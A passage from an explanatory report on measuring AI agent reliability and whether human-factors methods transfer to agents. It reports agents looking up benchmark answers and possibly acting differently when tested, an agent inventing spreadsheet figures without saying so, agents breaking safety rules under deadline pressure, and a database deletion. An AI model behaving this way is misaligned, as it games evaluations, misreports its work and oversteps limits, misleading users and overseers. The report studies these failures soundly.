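Detecting a smaller difference between two conditions takes more runs. If day-old records raise the failure rate from 5% to 30%, about 35 runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they raise it only to 10%, the same chance of detection requires about 435 runs in each.

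These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one request tend to end the same way. Thirty runs of a single request therefore provide a lot of information about that request but little about other customers' requests. The τ-bench test had 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs per model. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, the 130 runs would provide as much information about new tasks as single runs of 43 different tasks. A gap like the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.1%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (80.8%) would then be very weak evidence that one model is more reliable than the other.

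### When two features are worse together

Testing one feature at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the shop's refund tool has a check that blocks a second refund for the same charge. The table gives invented failure rates with and without the check.

| | Check working | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Current records | 2% | 3% |
| Day-old records | 2% | 30% |

A tester who starts with current records and a working check, then changes one at a time, would find that using day-old records doesn't affect the failure rate and that removing the check raises it from 2% to 3%. Adding the two effects predicts a 3% failure rate when the records are a day old and the check is missing, but the true rate is 30%. Testing each change alone misses this because the check limits failures from old records, and current records limit failures from removing the check.

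The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of features. Six yes-or-no features make 64 set-ups, or 2,240 runs at 35 runs each. Software testers often use fewer set-ups through pairwise testing, in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For these six features, six well-chosen set-ups are enough. If one of them fails badly, the tester needs further runs to find out which pair is responsible.

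Rabanser and colleagues changed the wording, formats and faults separately, so they couldn't measure how these interact. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) combined rewording with tool faults. Agents attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, at three levels of rewording, with and without faults. Code checked the final state of each run. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording, and to 84.0% when faults were added to that rewording.

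It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the two stresses made each other worse. The 96.9% success rate matches 155 of 160 runs, including runs with faults, although Gupta also presents it as the baseline without faults. If all five failures happened in the 80 runs with faults, the faults lowered success by about 6 points. With the heaviest rewording, 19 of 160 runs failed. The 84.0% implies that about 13 of those failures came with faults and six without, though no whole number of successes in 80 runs gives exactly 84.0%. On that split, the faults lowered success by about 9 points. Combining the stresses could therefore have caused as few as two extra failures in 80 runs.

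Gupta also suggests that a mixture of faults may help agents adapt, because 96.25% of runs succeeded with mixed faults and 93.75% with rate limits alone, but that difference is again only two runs. ReliabilityBench's design is more useful than its results, which come from two old models and two runs per combination.

### Do test results carry over to deployment?

Gupta advises that an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark will probably achieve 70% to 80% in production, but has no production data to support this. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three public failures, including the Replit database deletion. They suggest, for example, rewording the rule against deleting the database to see whether the agent still obeys it. But they chose these tests knowing what had gone wrong, and didn't run them on the agents involved. Neither study compared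 its scores with records from real deployments.

Synthetic tasks are one reason to doubt that test results predict failures in deployment. A simulated airline has tidy records and fixed policies, and its designers decide how often things go wrong. The frequency of each condition must therefore be measured in real deployments.

Test results also go out of date. The 15 models don't include Claude Opus 5 or any version of GPT-5.6, though other researchers have already tested both. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly because models, tools and data all change. A deployer could run a small fixed set of tests after each change, though it would detect only large effects.

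An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. The Princeton researchers found that their harness had given agents file paths containing the name of the GAIA benchmark. Agents could have identified the test from these paths, but the paths don't show how often they did or whether it changed their behaviour. In many runs, the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Agents could also access a file containing the correct answers. Princeton has since closed all three leaks.

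An agent that looks up the answers to a test gets an inflated score. An agent could also take more care in a test than it would with real customers, or less care if it thinks nothing is at stake. Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the systems of real companies.

Testers can measure the effect of such cues with a matched control. They give an agent the same tasks in two versions, one with the benchmark's name in the file path and one with a neutral name, and block access to the answers in both. They can also ask the agent whether it thought it was being tested, but only after the run, since the question itself might make it suspicious.

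To find out whether a test predicts failures in real use, a deployer has to write down a forecast before launch and later check a random sample of real runs using the same definition of failure. The sample should include runs that looked successful, because some failures don't lead to complaints, such as a refund given to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

Suppose the shop's tests gave failure rates of 1% with current records and 26% with outdated ones, and the shop expected 2% of requests to involve outdated records. The forecast failure rate is then 1.5%, or 30 failures in a sample of 2,000 runs. Chance alone could produce anything from about 19 to 41. If the sample contains 60, the shop should first count how many requests involved outdated records. If the share was 8%, the tests measured the agent's failure rates accurately, but the shop underestimated how often its records were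 outdated. If the share was 2%, the agent is failing more often than it did in the tests, and the tests left out something that affects the failure rate.

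## How do agents differ from human operators?

The same condition can affect agents and human operators differently, so figures from people who do the same job may mislead a deployer who has no test results for an agent. In HEART, a shortage of time multiplies a person's error probability by up to 11, whereas an agent short of time may produce a good answer too late to use.

### People and agents on the same work

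Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as checking attendance data and designing a logo. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with two models. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, though the agents' averages include tasks they failed.

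About 83% of the steps taken by people and agents matched, nearly always in the same order. An analyst who breaks a job into steps, as THERP requires, would therefore draw up similar lists for both and couldn't tell from them which was more likely to fail. People and agents differed in how they carried out each step. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design work, while people mostly used ordinary applications, where they could see each result as they produced it.

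Some of the agents' failures would be surprising in a person. One agent couldn't read images of bills, which people do easily, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other reports to use instead. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

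In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger language models still failed at some tasks that people find easy. A supervisor who checks only the hard cases will miss these failures.

Newer models have improved greatly on some easy tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models got the first total right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 such steps in a single turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432.

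### Fatigue

People get worse at noticing hazards as a long watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Time of day matters too, and Bell and Williams put the difference between the best and worst hours at a factor of 2.4. A language model has no biological fatigue, as Radpour (2026) points out in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, but its work can still get worse during a long run.

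Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on tasks with many dependent steps. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Part of this drop may come from early errors that spoil later steps, since the models rarely recovered from a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring each step against the model's previous total, right or wrong. Accuracy still fell. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors they planted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was much higher but still fell somewhat over the run. Earlier errors made no difference for models trained to reason before answering.

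*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "fatigue" for a decline within a run, but this is only an analogy. A tired person needs rest, while a harness can start a fresh run at any hour or correct the mistakes in the record. A deployer should therefore measure how accuracy changes with the number of steps, and can ignore the human figure for time of day. Sinha and colleagues also contrast the decline with people, who they say typically improve with practice, but this claim about people is an assumption.

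### Time pressure

Telling an agent to hurry is different from giving it less time. Marking a task urgent had no clear effect in the experiments with withheld records, but repeated reminders can have one. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated deals under a time limit. They closed the most deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency, fewer when every turn included the number of seconds left, and the fewest when they were told the limit only at the start.

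When time is really short, a person trades quality for speed unaided, whereas a deployer can make that trade for an agent by limiting its reasoning. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had 2.1 seconds to make an accept-or-reject decision. Its answers without written reasoning had an average gain of 0.049 on the study's scale, and 96.7% of them arrived in time. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning had an average gain of 0.526, but none arrived in time. The model may have reasoned longest where there was most to gain, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

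A deadline can also make it impossible to finish a task without breaking a rule. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, built such conflicts into their tests, for example by banning flights when only a flight would arrive in time. The right response was to refuse. They report that agents broke safety rules to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning made this worse because the models wrote justifications for breaking them. They call the cause "agentic pressure" and stress that it comes from the agent's situation and isn't a psychological state.

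### Unfamiliarity, poor feedback, local knowledge and memory

The evidence for four other conditions measures different things in people and in agents. In the first two rows, the figures for people are HEART's maximum multipliers, and those for agents come from experiments by Xu and colleagues on changed tools and by Kaynar and colleagues on faulty ones.

| Condition | Evidence about people | Evidence about agents | What is only assumed |
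|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Error up to 17 times as likely | With incomplete documentation, 63% success without experience of a tool and 23% with experience of an old version | Experience protects an agent as it protects a person |
| Poor feedback | Error up to 10 times as likely when information is hard to pick out | 42% correct answers when partial data looked complete, 56% when the result was empty | Agents and people find the same signals unclear |
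| Knowledge of the workplace | Two of three freelancers made a web page work on phones and tablets, unasked | Every agent made a page for laptops only | An employee would know the unwritten rules that an agent lacks |
| Memory between shifts | Freelancers often reread their instructions during long tasks, unlike agents | Success fell faster with task length when the harness shortened the history | An agent's saved notes work like a shift log |

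The freelancers were as new to the simulated company as the agents were, so the third row shows the value of general experience. A long-time employee might have a much larger advantage, or might rely on outdated habits.

A nurse who returns to a ward remembers much that isn't in the handover notes, but an agent that begins a new run has only what its training and harness provide. Mittal's study tested agents with a shortened history, which is only a rough stand-in for a handover. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the agent had the full history, and by 0.50 when it had only recent turns and a record of the current state. Agents may still use a full history poorly. Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests in which coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had already failed.

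### Do agents trust tools as people trust automation?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation show that people overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. An agent that accepts a wrong tool output may seem to make the same kind of error as a person, but for a different reason.

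In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) looked for this behaviour in models that check code for security flaws. They used pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and added notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. A false assurance that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven others. A false alarm that a fixed function lacked its check never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it because the model looked for the check and found it.

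People can react to false alarms differently from agents. Liu and Gao note that people often stop using an aid that raises many of them. Their experiment tested individual claims rather than a tool with a poor record, so it doesn't show whether a model would also stop using such a tool.

Some agents defer almost completely to their tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicts a research paper's subject from its text and citations. The largest model adopted the tool's answer at least 97.6% of the time, and its answers matched those it gave without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of cases, it made a single tool call and never checked a score that could have indicated a likely error.

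The agent had reason to do this, because it was prompted to consult its tools and the predictor was more accurate than the unaided model. For some papers, a simple lookup of related papers' subjects was even more accurate (81% against 71%), but the researchers had given that lookup to a separate agent.

Models can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) told models how their partners' reliability worked and what each check would cost. In 32 scenarios where a check wasn't worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the study's 324 scenarios. These models had no tools to run, and stating the costs explicitly may itself encourage checking. But the results suggest that over-trust is not a fixed trait of language models.

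Deployers can add checking where it's needed by building it into the harness. When Liu and Gao had a model verify each of the tool's claims in a separate call, the model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably help.

### Would a person have asked?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in logs of conversations between people and chat models, the users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of turns and the models in 2%. This difference doesn't show that a person in the agent's place would clarify more often, because users and assistants have different roles. In a separate collection where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of turns.

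Agents have trouble deciding when to ask for information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents database and coding tasks in which three to five necessary facts were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated colleague for the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

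Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. Opus resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Trinh and colleagues describe an experienced engineer who would ask before guessing, but their main results cover only models, so the size of any human advantage is assumed.

Agents sometimes ask when they don't need to. In the simulated workplace of *AutoBuddy* (2026), they stopped to ask in 28.9% of the business-system tasks they took up. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same account, and the agents mistook them for conflicting rules.

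How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on its harness. In *AM-Bench* (2026), this rate had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Unlike a company training its staff to ask, a deployer can change the harness for every copy of an agent at once.

### One mistake in many places

That uniformity can cause many deployments to fail at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 5% chance on any day of paying a refund twice. On average, 50 shops will do so each day. If the shops fail independently, the number will usually be between 36 and 64. If they all run the same agent and it always fails on the same days, the number will be zero on most days and 1,000 on about one day in 20. A forecast of the average rate would be right in both cases, but a bank that had to cover the losses would need much larger reserves in the second case.

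People's errors can cluster too, as they did at the British signals that many different drivers passed at red. Copies of one model share their training as well as their surroundings. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. If *n* forecasters have an error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

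*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4, and a majority vote among them adds little.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

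People might also agree on the more tempting wrong answers, so not all of the excess agreement is peculiar to models. The agreement still matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. That measure exaggerates the problem because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If one forecaster answered 50% to every question and another answered 55%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though they might share only ignorance of the outcomes and no mistaken belief.

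Evidence from agents at work is consistent with the quiz results. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and found that related configurations shared more kinds of failure. One such failure was transferring a customer to a human and then omitting the required closing steps. Replacing GLM-5 with GLM-5.2 in the same harness cut the number of distinct groups of failures from 35 to 6. An update can therefore remove a mistake from every deployment at once, or introduce one just as quickly.

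### Do a person and an agent together miss only 8%?

Correlated errors also limit how much an agent can add as a second check on a person. Radpour argues that even a mediocre agent can make a laboratory safer in this role. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the agent misses 40%, and their errors are independent, 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) get past both.

The multiplication is valid only if the agent is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the person has missed it. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only how much their misses overlap.

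| Share of the person's missed hazards that the agent also misses | Hazards that both miss, out of 100 | Reduction compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 40% (independent errors) | 8 | 60% |
| 60% | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 | 20% |
| 100% | 20 | None |

A person and an agent are likely to miss some of the same hazards even if neither influences the other, because some hazards are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the hazards are obvious and half are subtle. The person spots 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones, while the agent spots 90% and 30%. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.5% of the obvious hazards and 24.5% of the subtle ones, or 12.5% of all hazards. That is about half as many again as the 8% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates of 20% and 40%.

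Automation bias can erase the rest of the benefit. The agent misses 40 hazards in 100, and a person working alone would catch 32 of those 40. If the person relaxes when the agent reports nothing and catches only 20 of them, both miss the other 20, which is as many as the person alone would have missed among all 100. The benefit also depends on the person acting on the hazards the agent reports.

Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to an agent, but expects them to stay mostly uncorrelated when the agent only advises, partly because models don't tire or get used to danger as people do. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support, but that drop doesn't show how often people and the AI made the same errors. A laboratory could measure this by planting known hazards, having a person and an agent look for them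 separately, and counting those that both missed. A further trial with the two working together would show whether the person checks less carefully.

### Do human-factors methods transfer to agents?

Radpour's use of the Swiss cheese model reflects the view that human factors methods transfer to agents because they describe the work situation. A missing check or a misleading label exists whoever does the work. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a design for an AI assistant in nuclear control rooms, separates fixed conditions such as equipment labels, which an auditor can easily inspect, from changing ones such as workload and stress. The fixed conditions seem easiest to apply to agents. Wang and colleagues' classification of 695 incidents also supports this view. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much work it does between points of user involvement,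 which the deployer decides.

The opposing view is that the methods assume human psychology. In SPAR-H, an analyst rates the operator's stress, which has no clear equivalent in an agent. Even when the same term is used for humans and agents, such as fatigue or time pressure, the mechanism can be different. Xiao and colleagues object that the methods analyse a single operator. This makes them a poor fit for 1,000 copies of a model, which can all fail at the same time.

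Each side is right about a different part of the methods. The list of conditions is a good source of hypotheses. For example, HEART includes the need to unlearn an old technique, which would have pointed a tester towards the agents that kept using a renamed field. But the multipliers describe people, so an analyst who applied them to an agent would get a precise-looking number with no evidence behind it.

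To test whether a condition that makes people fail affects agents as much, researchers could give both groups the same tasks with and without that condition and compare how much each group's error rate rises. The freelancer study compared people and agents under only one set of conditions, so it can show which group failed more often, but not how a particular condition affects each group.
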